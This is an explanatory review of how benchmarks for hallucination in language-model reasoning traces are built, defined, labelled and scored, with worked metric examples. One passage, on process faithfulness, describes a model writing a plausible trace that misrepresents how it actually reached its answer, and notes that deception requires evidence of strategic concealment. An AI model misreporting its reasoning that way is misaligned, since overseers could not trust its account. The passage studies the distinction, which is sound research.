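# Benchmarks for Detecting Hallucination in Model Reasoning: How They Are Built, Labelled and Balanced

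## What a reasoning-hallucination benchmark contains

Many current large language models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. A trace can read smoothly and still contain a wrong date, an invented theorem or an incorrect sum. Researchers call such errors reasoning hallucinations, though they disagree about how broadly to apply the term. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, uses "hallucination" for generated content that lacks support under the reference frame of the task. A detector is any method that flags a trace, or a step within one, as hallucinated. A benchmark tests detectors using traces whose errors are already marked and a rule for comparing a detector's output with those marks.

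Earlier hallucination test sets mostly covered short answers, dialogue and summaries. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reviewed three of them, RAGTruth, HaluEval and FAVA, and found that none systematically included reasoning tasks. Other test sets did label individual reasoning steps, but mainly in mathematics. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts marked the earliest error in 3,400 model-written solutions to maths problems. MR-Ben, a 2024 set described in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), covers physics, logic and medicine as well. DeltaBench, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), added programming and general reasoning, with 1,236 traces that average about 4,400 tokens (word fragments) each.

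### The parts, and a running example

A benchmark question might ask how many years before the first crewed Moon landing the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1. The launch was in 1957 and the landing in 1969, so the reference answer, the known correct answer supplied with the question, is 12. Here are three traces a model might write.

| Trace | Step 1: Sputnik 1 | Step 2: Moon landing | Step 3: subtraction | Answer |
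|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1957 | 1969 | 1969 − 1957 = 12 | 12 |
| B | 1958 | 1969 | 1969 − 1958 = 11 | 11 |
| C | 1958 | 1970 | 1970 − 1958 = 12 | 12 |

After the question and the trace, the third part of a benchmark item is the evidence used to judge what is correct. In this example, the evidence is general knowledge of history, but a builder could supply an encyclopedia page instead. If that page wrongly gave 1958, the first step of trace B would be faithful to its source but factually wrong.

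The fourth part is the unit that carries the label. Some researchers label only the final answer. The detector in *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) reads the whole trace, but its developers score it on whether it finds hallucination in the final answer, and by that standard trace C is clean. Others label each step, or a span of text, such as the date "1958". He and colleagues grouped steps into larger sections, an average of 16 per trace, because long traces contain many steps too small to be worth an annotator's time.

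A benchmark also has a label set and a label source. The smallest label set has two values, faulty and sound. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses a language model to label every sentence of another model's trace as hallucinated, not hallucinated or free of factual content. The labelling model is given an article, a question about the article, and the other model's trace and answer. For a second set of questions, it got the same prompt but no web search, because searching on every sentence of a long trace costs too much. Labels can also come from people, or from a rule that matches the final answer against the reference answer. Some builders use rollouts, which are fresh completions sampled from a partial trace to see whether it still reaches the reference answer. When builders insert errors into traces on purpose, rather than collect the ones models make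 naturally, the record of those insertions can serve as the label source.

The last part is the metric, the formula that turns all the comparisons between detector and labels into a number.

### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, put these parts into symbols. Their subject is hallucination detection in text generally, but the account carries over to reasoning traces without much change. They write a benchmark as

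$$B = (D, p, g, \mathcal{L}, \lambda, \mu)$$

where $D$ is the distribution of items, $p$ the provenance of the errors (how they came to be in the text), $g$ the unit, $\mathcal{L}$ the label set, $\lambda$ the rule for assigning labels and $\mu$ the metric. Each item has four elements: a question $x$, a model output $y$, evidence $E$ and a label $\ell$. The score of a detector $d$ is then

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right], \qquad \hat{\ell} = \Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big)$$

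To compute the score, one runs the detector on the question, the trace and the evidence, converts its output into the form the benchmark requires, compares the result with the label, and averages over the benchmark's items. The score therefore depends on both the detector $d$ and the benchmark $B$. Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks are similar enough in what they count as an error, in their units, labels, metrics and items, and in the conversion step $\Pi$.

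Many detectors give each step a score between 0 and 1, but ProcessBench requires the position of the first error, so the scores have to be converted. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) predicts an error at the first step that scores below 0.5. He and colleagues doubted that thresholds tuned on other datasets would work for DeltaBench's long traces, so they flagged a section if its score fell more than one standard deviation below the mean for the whole dataset. Under this rule, whether a section passes depends partly on which other traces are in the dataset.

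Changing the items can affect a detector's score even more. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that three leading models of the time wrote to recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps. One detector, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The task (find the first error) and the scoring formula were the same, but Hard2Verify had harder problems, solutions from stronger models and stricter annotators. Each score therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the detector.

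### Three detection tasks

A detector may have to decide whether a trace is faulty, where it first goes wrong, or what kind of error it contains.

Checking only final answers misses some faulty traces. Trace A is sound, and B and C are faulty. This check catches B but passes C, because the two wrong dates in C cancel out and its answer matches the reference answer. Real traces like C are common, at least on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues looked at solutions with correct final answers and found an erroneous step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. The solutions came from open models available in 2024, and the rates may well differ for current ones.

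Finding the first faulty step is a harder test. The correct output is "none" for trace A and step 1 for both B and C. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) points out that most existing detectors judge the trace as a whole and cannot locate the first faulty step.

Step 3 of trace B shows why a benchmark might score only the first error. The subtraction is valid but uses a wrong date. Zheng and colleagues considered the correctness of such steps debatable, so they asked their annotators only for the earliest error. Pandit and colleagues applied a stricter rule, counting any step derived from a mistake as a mistake. Under that rule, trace B has two wrong steps and trace C has three. Under a more lenient rule that judges each step by itself, B has one and C has two. The first error is step 1 under either rule, which is a good practical reason for scoring it.

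A reported score for "detecting reasoning errors" could measure any of three tasks. Pandit and colleagues had a label for every step, so they could score detectors on all three using the same traces. GPT-5 scored 85.8 at judging every step, 89.5 at judging whether the whole solution was correct, and 69.7 at identifying the first error.

The third task is to name the type of error. Yu and colleagues separate unsupported premises from invalid inferences, and record separately whether later steps reuse an error. Trace B has an unsupported premise in step 1, which step 3 reuses. Trace C has unsupported premises in steps 1 and 2. Neither contains an invalid inference, since both subtractions are correct. A fourth trace might give the right dates, 1957 and 1969, but conclude 11. Its answer would be the same as B's, but its error would be an invalid inference, which is fixed by redoing the subtraction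 rather than looking up the date. Builders differ on whether to attempt this task. Zheng and colleagues did not require their annotators to label types, because they thought deliberate categorization was intractable. He and colleagues sorted the errors in DeltaBench into 23 types.

### LLM judges and process reward models

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an answer or a step is wrong. It can be the source of the labels, as in the sentence-by-sentence labelling of articles and traces, or the detector under test, and readers should check which role it has. Builders use LLM judges because human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists their recurring biases, which include sensitivity to the length and position of the text and a tendency to favour the judge's own output. Asking a judge the same question twice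 does not expose these biases. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers, not on reasoning traces, and found that two of them gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but still favoured one position in the pair by more than ten percentage points.

A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a reasoning trace. Its counterpart, the outcome reward model, scores only the final answer, and so has no obvious reason to mark down trace C. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the standard form as

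$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s_{1:t}$ the steps up to and including step $t$, $f_\theta$ the trained network, and $\sigma$ a function that maps the network's output to a value between 0 and 1. A low $r_t$ means the model rates step $t$ as probably wrong, so a good process reward model should give step 1 a low score on traces B and C. Training such a model requires step labels, which come from people, automated procedures or both.

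### The metrics

Suppose a detector reads 100 traces and decides whether each is faulty. The counts below are invented.

| | Labelled faulty | Labelled sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the trace | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Detector passes the trace | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of a population that belongs to a given class. Here the class is faulty traces, and the prevalence is 20%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of faulty traces that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 0.75. Specificity is the share of sound traces that it passes: 72 of 80, or 0.90. Precision is the share of flagged traces that really are faulty: 15 of 23, or 0.65. F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean,

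$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 0.70. The harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot make up for poor precision with high recall.

Precision and F1 depend on prevalence. On a set with 60 faulty traces and 40 sound ones, the same detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 45 of the faulty traces and 4 of the sound ones. Its precision would rise to 0.92 and its F1 to 0.83, even though the detector has not improved. In the benchmark that Shapiro and colleagues assembled, the share of hallucinated items ranges from about 30% in some groups of tasks to about 95% in others. At 95%, a detector that flagged every item would have an F1 of 0.97 and a specificity of zero.

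Metric names can also be misleading. The "F1" in ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, and it does not use precision. If the detector in the table also identified the right step every time it detected a fault, its ProcessBench-style F1 would be 0.82, and it would be the same in the set with 60 faulty traces. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula and call it Balanced F1, but their "true positive rate" is accuracy on the correct items, not sensitivity to faults. He and colleagues compute an F1 for each trace and call the average macro-F1, while Shapiro and colleagues use macro-F1 for a score that weights each group of tasks equally.

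Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is useful for comparing one annotator with another, or an LLM judge with people. The formula, as Norman and colleagues give it, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each rater handed out labels at their usual rate but without regard to the item. Read the table as a comparison between two raters. They agree on 87 traces of 100, so $p_o$ is 0.87. By chance both would say "faulty" in 0.23 × 0.20 of cases and "sound" in 0.77 × 0.80, which makes $p_e$ about 0.66 and kappa about 0.62. Now replace the first rater with one who calls every trace sound without reading it. Raw agreement is still 80%, but $p_e$ is also 0.80, and kappa is zero.

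## What counts as a hallucination in a chain of reasoning

Two annotators may label the same trace differently because one overlooked an error or because they define "hallucination" differently. More careful checking won't resolve a difference in definitions. Benchmark builders use at least three. The broadest covers any wrong step, a narrower one covers only false claims stated as fact, and another covers only persuasive traces that reach a wrong conclusion.

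### Any wrong step

Shapiro and colleagues use the broad definition in HUB, the benchmark they assembled from existing labelled datasets. They define a hallucination as any output that is unfaithful to its task specification. A factual hallucination contradicts established reality. A logical hallucination starts from the right premises but draws an inference that the task's rules do not allow. In one of their examples, a user lists a peach, a strawberry, a banana, a carrot, two apples and four grapes, and asks how many fruits there are. The model counts the carrot as a fruit and adds 1+1+1+1+2+4 to get 11. The sum is 10, and the correct count is 9. Shapiro and colleagues class both mistakes as logical hallucinations.

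Shapiro and colleagues justify this by analogy with tasks in which a model answers from a retrieved document, where researchers already call a statement a hallucination if the document does not support it. In a maths or logic problem, they argue, the premises and rules of inference take the document's place, so an invalid step is also an unsupported statement. The analogy fits the faulty sum well but the carrot less well, since the question contains no information about whether a carrot is a fruit. That mistake looks more like a false belief about the world.

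The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines hallucination broadly, including misapplied logic and unsupported inferences in output that appears valid. It also describes a step-scoring model whose error classes include both calculation errors and fabrication.

The broad definition lets benchmark builders reuse reasoning errors that other people have already labelled. HUB's reasoning items, for example, come from CriticBench. Shapiro and colleagues checked samples of CriticBench's labels against their own definition and found about 90% agreement. The remaining 10% could be labelling mistakes or differences in definition. But the broad definition also makes "hallucination" mean little more than "error", so a detector could score well by spotting bad arithmetic even if it can't spot invented facts.

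### Only false claims stated as fact

A narrower definition excludes wrong answers that express uncertainty. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic question answering. In HalluScore, one of its two datasets, annotators marked an answer as a hallucination if it presented an unsupported or fabricated claim as fact. If a wrong answer came with hesitation or an admission of not knowing, they recorded an ordinary error instead. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was at least 0.94 for each of the 17 models, so people can evidently apply the rule consistently. The competition's items are answers to factual questions, not reasoning traces, but a benchmark builder could apply the same rule to traces.

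Annotators for the competition's other dataset, HalluTruthQA, instead read the whole response and marked it as hallucinated if any claim was false, unsupported or misleading, even when the main answer was right. Their guidelines make no exception for hedging. In one subtask, the organisers mixed the two datasets for development but tested on HalluScore alone. The winning system's AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated item above a random sound one, fell from 94% to 77%. Alansari and colleagues attribute the fall to HalluScore's questions, which its builders chose because they reliably make models hallucinate. The change of definition may also have contributed, but the two effects can't be separated using these results.

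Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give a reason for treating hedged claims separately: "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and an annotator should not collapse one into the other. On their definition, an output $y$ written in response to an input $x$ is a hallucination if and only if

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{such that}\ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

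Here $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the output that a user can observe, $W$ is the reference world that determines what is true, $P$ is a policy for resolving conflicts between sources, and $T$ returns true, false or unknown. The statement "X is likely true" falls outside the definition unless the output states something testable, such as a 70% probability. $T$ returns unknown for a claim that nobody can check, so such a claim is not a hallucination either. Yu and colleagues instead test for lack of support, so they count even a true claim as a failure if the task requires a supplied document to support it and the document does not.

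Exempting hedged mistakes matters more for reasoning traces than for short answers, because models hedge often while they reason. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked models about the technical specifications of internet protocols. Traces that ended in hallucinated answers to accurately worded questions averaged 37 hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "maybe", against 17 in traces that ended in correct answers. The hallucinated traces were longer, but they also had more hedging words per thousand tokens, about 26 against 16. The exemption could therefore leave a fair number of mistakes uncounted in the traces that contain the most, depending on how often the hedge and the mistake fall in the same sentence.

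### Only persuasive traces that end badly

*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "reasoning hallucination" only for traces that are logically coherent but factually incorrect and lead to persuasive but faulty conclusions. The paper focuses on these because a false statement is harder to notice in an orderly argument, and users are more likely to trust it. It compares the effect to the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed but misleading account more credible than a simpler one.

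This definition emphasizes the errors most likely to deceive someone. It excludes traces that are obviously muddled, and also trace C, whose conclusion is correct. Taken literally, it excludes invalid inferences too, though Sun and colleagues elsewhere describe the same kind of trace as "logically flawed but persuasive", and their test set, ReTruthQA, includes mathematics. Persuasiveness also depends on the reader, since a proof that convinces a student may not convince a mathematician. A benchmark builder using this definition would therefore have to specify whom the trace must persuade.

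### Misreporting the process is a different fault

All three definitions concern whether the written reasoning is true or valid. They don't cover whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, which Yu and colleagues call process faithfulness. Suppose a model had memorized the answer 12 and then wrote trace A as a justification. Every step would be true and valid, so the trace would contain no hallucination, but it would misrepresent how the model got the answer. Trace B could be the reverse, an accurate record of a model that used 1958 and therefore answered 11.

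An annotator with an encyclopedia can check the dates in trace B, but to find out whether the model relied on them, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by changing the date in step 1 and seeing whether the answer changes. Yu and colleagues stress that agreement between the trace's text and the answer is not enough to show that one caused the other. To call a trace deceptive, they also require evidence of strategic misrepresentation or goal-directed concealment. A false statement is not such evidence, even if the model repeats it.

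Some researchers merge the two notions. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025), a study of smaller reasoning models, marks an explanation as hallucinated if it scores at least 4 for plausibility and at most 2 for faithfulness to the underlying computation. By that rule, the memorized version of trace A would probably count as a hallucination and the honest trace B would not. A detector that checks facts and inferences cannot produce those labels, so its score against them would be a poor measure of how well it finds errors.

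### Five hard cases

The table applies each of the three definitions to five cases where they might disagree. The entries are inferred from the definitions' wording, because none of the three groups classifies all five cases.

| Case | Any wrong step | False claim stated as fact | Persuasive trace, wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid step from a false premise (trace B, step 3) | Depends on the rule for inherited errors | Yes, if the step asserts that the gap was 11 years | Yes, as part of the whole trace |
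| Right answer from wrong steps (trace C) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Error that the model later corrects, with a right answer | Yes | Depends on whether the correction cancels the claim | No |
| Supposition that the model tries and abandons | No, if it reasons validly from the supposition | No | No |
| True but irrelevant step | No | No | No |

Step 3 of trace B is hard to label because it contains a true claim, "1969 − 1958 = 11", and a false one, "Sputnik 1 flew 11 years before the Moon landing". An annotator who checks only the arithmetic will pass the step, while one who reads it as an answer to the question will fail it. Yu and colleagues avoid having to choose between pass and fail by recording reused errors separately.

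The definition that Liu and colleagues propose covers only claims that the user can observe, and some companies hide the trace or show only a summary. Oddly, the two wrong dates in trace C would therefore be hallucinations if the company displayed the trace, but not if it displayed only the answer.

Corrected errors are common enough to change a benchmark's statistics. Lu, Liu and colleagues found that models introduced an average of 6.7 false claims of their own in traces that ended in hallucinated answers to accurately worded questions. The models adopted about 46% of these claims, corrected 42% and rejected the rest. An annotator who marks every false claim would count 6.7 errors per trace on average, while one who marks only the claims the model adopted would count about 3.1. Even traces that ended in correct answers averaged 0.7 false claims.

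An abandoned line of thought differs from a corrected error if the model never asserted anything. A model might write that if the launch was in 1958 the gap would be 11 years, then start checking the date and never return to the idea. The conditional is true even if the date is wrong. Lu, Liu and colleagues mark the end of such a branch with a "drop edge", which they also use when a model eliminates wrong options in a multiple-choice question. But models often leave out the "if", and the annotator then has to guess whether the sentence was a supposition or a claim.

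A true but irrelevant step, such as a mention of Sputnik 1's weight, is not an error under any of the three definitions. *Reasoning Denoiser* treats irrelevant and repetitive steps as noise and filters them out before the trace goes to a detector. But a step that uses the irrelevant fact can be an error. Subtracting the weight from a date, for example, would be invalid even if the weight were accurate. Sun and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B maths problems with a plausible but irrelevant phrase added, and the phrase misled the model in some of its steps.

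### Labels for one step and for everything so far

Many of these disagreements are about how an early error affects later steps. One solution is to give each step two labels. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this for about 8,200 usable traces, with the aim of building a detector that can flag hallucinations while a model is still writing. The step-level label records whether the current step introduces incorrect or unsupported information. The prefix-level label records whether the trace up to and including that step has entered a hallucinated state. In trace B, the step labels would be hallucinated, clean, clean, if the annotator decides that the subtraction introduces nothing new. All three prefix labels would be hallucinated, because the trace never corrects the wrong date.

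The questions came from existing collections of multi-step problems, and three models wrote the traces. Each sentence counted as one step.

| Share labelled hallucinated | LLaMA | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 38.8% | 36.0% | 13.7% |
| Prefixes | 59.0% | 50.7% | 27.6% |
| Final answers | 73.5% | 66.6% | 48.3% |

The hallucinated share rises down each column because errors persist. After one wrong sentence, many later prefixes can count as hallucinated even when their last sentence is correct, so the share is higher for prefixes than for steps. It is lower for prefixes than for final answers because it also counts the prefixes that come before the first error.

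Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the labels. It first checked whether each final answer had the same meaning as the reference answer. Lu, Pan and colleagues then put that verdict into the prompt for labelling the steps. If the answer was incorrect, Claude had to find where the reasoning went wrong and make sure the last prefix label reflected the failure. If the answer was right, it had to check whether the trace had corrected any earlier errors.

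An automatic filter then discarded any trace whose last prefix label did not match the correctness of the answer. It also removed traces with implausible jumps, such as a prefix label that returned to clean at a hallucinated step after five or more hallucinated prefixes. Finally, experts reviewed 5% of the remaining traces and agreed with the labels more than 96% of the time. Lu, Pan and colleagues describe this as human-level reliability, but that claim would need a figure for how often two experts agree with each other. The 96% also applies only to traces that passed the filter, which for LLaMA were about 2,500 of 3,400. The missing quarter probably includes many of the hardest traces to label.

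Trace C reaches a right answer through wrong steps. Claude would presumably mark steps 1 and 2 as hallucinated and step 3 as clean. If it also marked the last prefix as hallucinated, the filter would discard the trace. If it marked that prefix as clean, the trace would pass as a valid recovery, although the model never corrected either date. The experts checked whether supposed recoveries were real corrections or lucky guesses, but only in their 5% sample. The prefix labels therefore follow the final answer partly because of the filter, and a detector that only guessed whether the answer was right would get some credit for tracking the reasoning.

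The choice of label also affects a detector's score. On the LLaMA traces, the prefix detector that Lu, Pan and colleagues trained reached an AUC of 87% over all prefixes, but only 73% on the last prefix of each trace, which determines whether the answer counts as hallucinated.

### Errors the model would not make if asked directly

None of these labels records why a step is wrong. A model might write 1958 because it never learned the date of the launch, or it might make that mistake in a long argument even though it can give the right date when asked directly. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test to separate the two cases. The researchers gave 2,500 sampled problems to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to judge the final answers. Where an answer was wrong, the larger model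 located the hallucinated step and classified it as either a conflict with the context or a factual hallucination. It then rewrote each factual hallucination as a standalone question, which the researchers put to the small model without the rest of the trace.

Hu and colleagues recorded a knowledge gap if the small model still answered wrongly, and a context-sensitive factual hallucination if it answered correctly. Context-sensitive hallucinations made up nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases, and knowledge gaps were rarer in the stronger of the two models. These results seem to conflict with the account by Lu, Liu and colleagues, in which both of the main types of hallucination involve a fact the model has not learned.

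The 70% figure needs some caution. A model that gets a date right only some of the time could by chance get it wrong in the trace and right in isolation. Asking each question repeatedly in both settings would help separate chance from the influence of context. The procedure also has no category for invalid inferences, so the larger model would have to put a wrong sum in one of the two existing categories. Hu and colleagues examined only traces with wrong final answers, so errors like those in trace C are missing.

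Even so, the test shows why some detectors might do better under one definition than another. A detector that samples several answers to the same question and checks them for inconsistency may catch an error on a fact the model can state correctly. It is much less likely to catch an error the model makes consistently. A benchmark with a single label, "hallucinated", combines both kinds of error.

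### Which disagreements are about definition

Two benchmarks define hallucination differently if perfect annotators would still give the same trace different labels under each. By this test, the gap between 38.8% of steps and 73.5% of answers in the LLaMA traces comes from the definition, because the traces and the labelling model are the same. LLaMA's 38.8% and DeepSeek's 13.7% were measured with the same definition on different traces, so the definition does not explain that gap.

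Four choices in defining a hallucination affect scores: whether to count invalid inferences, false claims that are hedged, valid steps that rely on an earlier error, and traces that later correct an error or reach the right answer. Harder questions, stronger models and careless annotators also change scores, but under any definition. For example, one detector scores lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench. Different rules for steps that rely on an earlier error cannot explain the drop, because both scores depend only on the first error in a trace.

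Benchmark builders can leave some of these questions open by having annotators label every step and record separately whether the model reused, corrected or dropped each error. Users can then recompute the benchmark under several definitions. If each trace has only one label, a user who prefers another definition has to relabel the traces.

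## Where the faulty reasoning comes from: natural, elicited and injected errors

Benchmark builders need reasoning traces that contain hallucinations. A natural error is one that a model made while doing the task normally. An elicited error is also the model's own, but someone set up the conditions to make it likely. An injected error is one that a person, a program or a prompted model deliberately wrote into a trace.

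The error in trace B, which dates Sputnik 1 to 1958, could have any of these origins. If a model wrote 1958 in reply to the plain question, the error is natural. If the question mentioned "the 1958 launch" and the model repeated the date, the error is elicited. If a builder took trace A and changed 1957 to 1958, the error is injected.

The origin of a benchmark's errors affects a detector's score because it affects which errors the benchmark contains. Belikova and Rykov describe origin as shaping $D$, the distribution of items. Builders can choose the mix of errors if they inject them, but natural errors come in whatever mix the model produces. An injected error may also have odd wording or fit badly with the surrounding steps.

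Some errors are hard to classify as natural or elicited. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) present TRIVIA+, a set of answers to questions that come with reference documents. To find enough hallucinations, they put questions to a large commercial model, kept those where its answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer, and had two other models answer them. They count the resulting errors as natural because nobody told the models to hallucinate or edited their answers. But they selected questions that the first model appeared to have got wrong, which brings the method closer to elicitation.

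### An error and its label can have different origins

People labelled the natural errors in ProcessBench, while Lu, Pan and colleagues used an LLM judge to label natural errors. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to inject errors into medical reasoning and had physicians review the labels. Readers therefore can't tell from the source of a benchmark's errors who or what decided the labels.

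The word "synthetic" can describe either the errors or their labels. Belikova and Rykov apply it to errors that somebody constructed. In *PRMBench*, a set of maths solutions for testing process reward models, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) use it in a table column headed "Annotator". A "synthetic" benchmark could therefore contain natural errors with machine-made labels, or injected errors that a doctor has checked.

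### Why builders inject errors

Injected errors take less human work to label than natural ones, because the builder already knows which step contains the error and what type it is. To label a natural error, someone has to read the trace and find it. PRMBench, which injects errors, has 83,456 step labels for 6,216 items, and its human checkers read only a tenth of the items. ProcessBench uses natural errors, so experts had to read every solution.

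Injection can also supply types of error that models rarely make. In PRMBench, each of the eight categories that contain errors has between 750 and 758 items, a balance that natural errors would be very unlikely to produce. Each injected error also provides a matched pair of traces, one from before the edit and one from after, so a researcher can check whether adding the error alone changes a detector's verdict.

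### Writing an error into a correct trace

*FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) injects six types of error into maths solutions. A faulty step may contradict the question, contradict an earlier step, fail to follow an instruction, contain a miscalculation, misstate a real-world fact, or include an invented claim that nobody can verify. For example, a step contradicts the question if it subtracts three apples when two were given away in the question.

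One way to inject errors is to start from a published solution and work through it step by step. A language model first decides whether each step suits a given type of error. A factual error needs a step that mentions a real-world fact, and a calculation error needs a step that contains a calculation. Llama-3-70B then writes the next step with the error in it, given the problem, the correct steps so far, instructions for one type of error and two worked examples. The instructions ask for errors that sound plausible and aren't obvious.

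Li and colleagues used this method to expand 800 solutions from each of two maths collections into 12,000 items, balanced across the six types. They chose Llama-3-70B after a trial with 50 examples per type, in which it succeeded about as often as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a much lower cost. They score detectors on these items against the record of injected errors.

Song and colleagues edited whole solutions instead. They took error-free solutions from PRM800K, a collection in which people had marked every step, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to contain a specified kind of error, using a different prompt for each kind. Automatic rules discarded outputs with the wrong structure, and five volunteers then checked 10% of the items. The average item has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty. A ninth category contains alternative correct solutions by another model, to test whether a detector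 wrongly flags them.

### Several errors in one trace

Real traces often contain more than one error, so Zheng, Wang and colleagues also built composite errors. They began with seven collections of medical questions, some with expert explanations. For the others, a model wrote the reasoning, and they kept only chains that reached the reference answer. They then marked which steps in each chain are prerequisites for others and which matter for the patient's safety. These annotations help determine which of 14 error types a chain can take, and where.

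Each error type has its own editing operation, such as replacing a medical fact, removing a safety check, deleting a prerequisite or changing a number. Three language models take turns making the edits. They first apply each chosen type separately, producing up to three versions of a chain, each with one type of error. The builders then combine two or three of these into a composite, favouring errors that differ in category, position and severity. In one test item, the edited chain contains an invented result for AFP, a blood test, at step 5 and uses it in steps 8 and 9, but still ends with the right answer, as trace C does.

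A program compares the text before and after each edit and corrects the list of changed steps. This confirms where the text changed, but not whether the change made the reasoning wrong. To check that, 86 physicians reviewed 14,982 candidate items, and a second physician checked nearly all of the reviews. Cohen's kappa was 0.69 on a sample of 1,000 items that two physicians labelled independently. A physician's correction took effect only if at least two of three language models supported it; otherwise, the builders discarded the item.

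### Making the later steps follow from the error

Suppose a builder changes 1957 to 1958 in step 1 of trace A and leaves the rest alone. Step 3 still reads 1969 − 1957 = 12, which now contradicts step 1. A model that had relied on 1958 would have written 1969 − 1958 = 11, as in trace B. A detector could catch the edited trace by comparing the two steps, without using the launch date of Sputnik 1, but it would probably miss trace B because the steps there agree.

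*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) avoids this by recomputing every step after the error. It uses logic puzzles written in symbols, where a program called a prover can test whether a conclusion follows from what came before. The method has five stages.

1. Build a correct chain of steps from a pool of rule templates, using the prover to verify each step.
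2. Choose a step $k$ and an error that suits the rule in use there. If the rule says that exactly one of two statements is true, for example, the faulty step might conclude that both are false.
3. Check that the edit really is an error.
4. Add the false conclusion to the known facts and have the prover recompute all the later steps.
5. Translate both chains into English, with the same names and background story.

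Write $s^+_t$ for step $t$ of the correct chain, $s^-_t$ for step $t$ of the faulty one, and $\mathcal{P}_k$ for everything established before step $k$. For most error types, the finished pair must satisfy

$$s^-_t = s^+_t \ \text{ for all } t<k, \qquad \mathcal{P}_k \nvdash s^-_k$$

The chains are identical up to the error, and the conclusion of the faulty step can't be derived from what precedes it. If the prover can still derive the conclusion, Chi and Wang reject the item.

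This test fails for structural errors, where the reasoning is invalid but the conclusion may still be true. In one of their examples, about a baker, the faulty chain uses a rule before establishing a fact that the rule requires, yet still reaches the correct conclusion. For errors like this, they instead check for a reversed rule, a missing dependency or a circular argument.

The prover checks the symbols, not the English sentences, so a mistranslation could remove or add an error. The range of errors is also narrow. Confusions between "and", "or" and "exactly one of" make up 54% of the 20,000 training items, partly because the rule templates produce them easily. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning.

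### Two ways an injection record can be wrong

An injection record describes what the builder tried to do, and Chen and colleagues point out that it can be wrong in two ways. First, the edit may introduce no error. A model told to corrupt step 1 of trace A might change "1957" to "October 1957", which is still true, and the record would then mark a sound step as hallucinated. Second, the supposedly clean trace may already contain an error. If a builder started from trace C because its answer was right, and then corrupted step 3, the record would put the first error at step 3 when it is really at step 1, and a detector that correctly flagged step 1 would lose marks.

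The four methods guard against these failures to different degrees.

| Method | Check on the starting trace | Check on the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Published worked solutions | A model first judges whether the step suits the error type |
| Song and colleagues | People had marked every step correct | Rules on structure; five volunteers read 10% of items |
| Zheng, Wang and colleagues | Expert authorship, or a match with the reference answer | Text comparison, physicians, and a vote by three models |
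| Chi and Wang | Prover | Prover, or rules for structural errors |

Edits that introduce no error are fairly common. Song and colleagues' volunteers judged over 92% of the edits they read to be correct and reasonable. If their sample was representative, up to about 500 of the benchmark's 6,216 items could have a faulty edit, and nobody has checked most of them. For 1,600 candidates in the medical set, or 11% of those reviewed, physicians proposed corrections that the three models did not support, so the physicians must have disagreed with at least that share of the records. Zheng, Wang and colleagues discarded these items, which probably also removed many of the cases hardest for a language model to judge.

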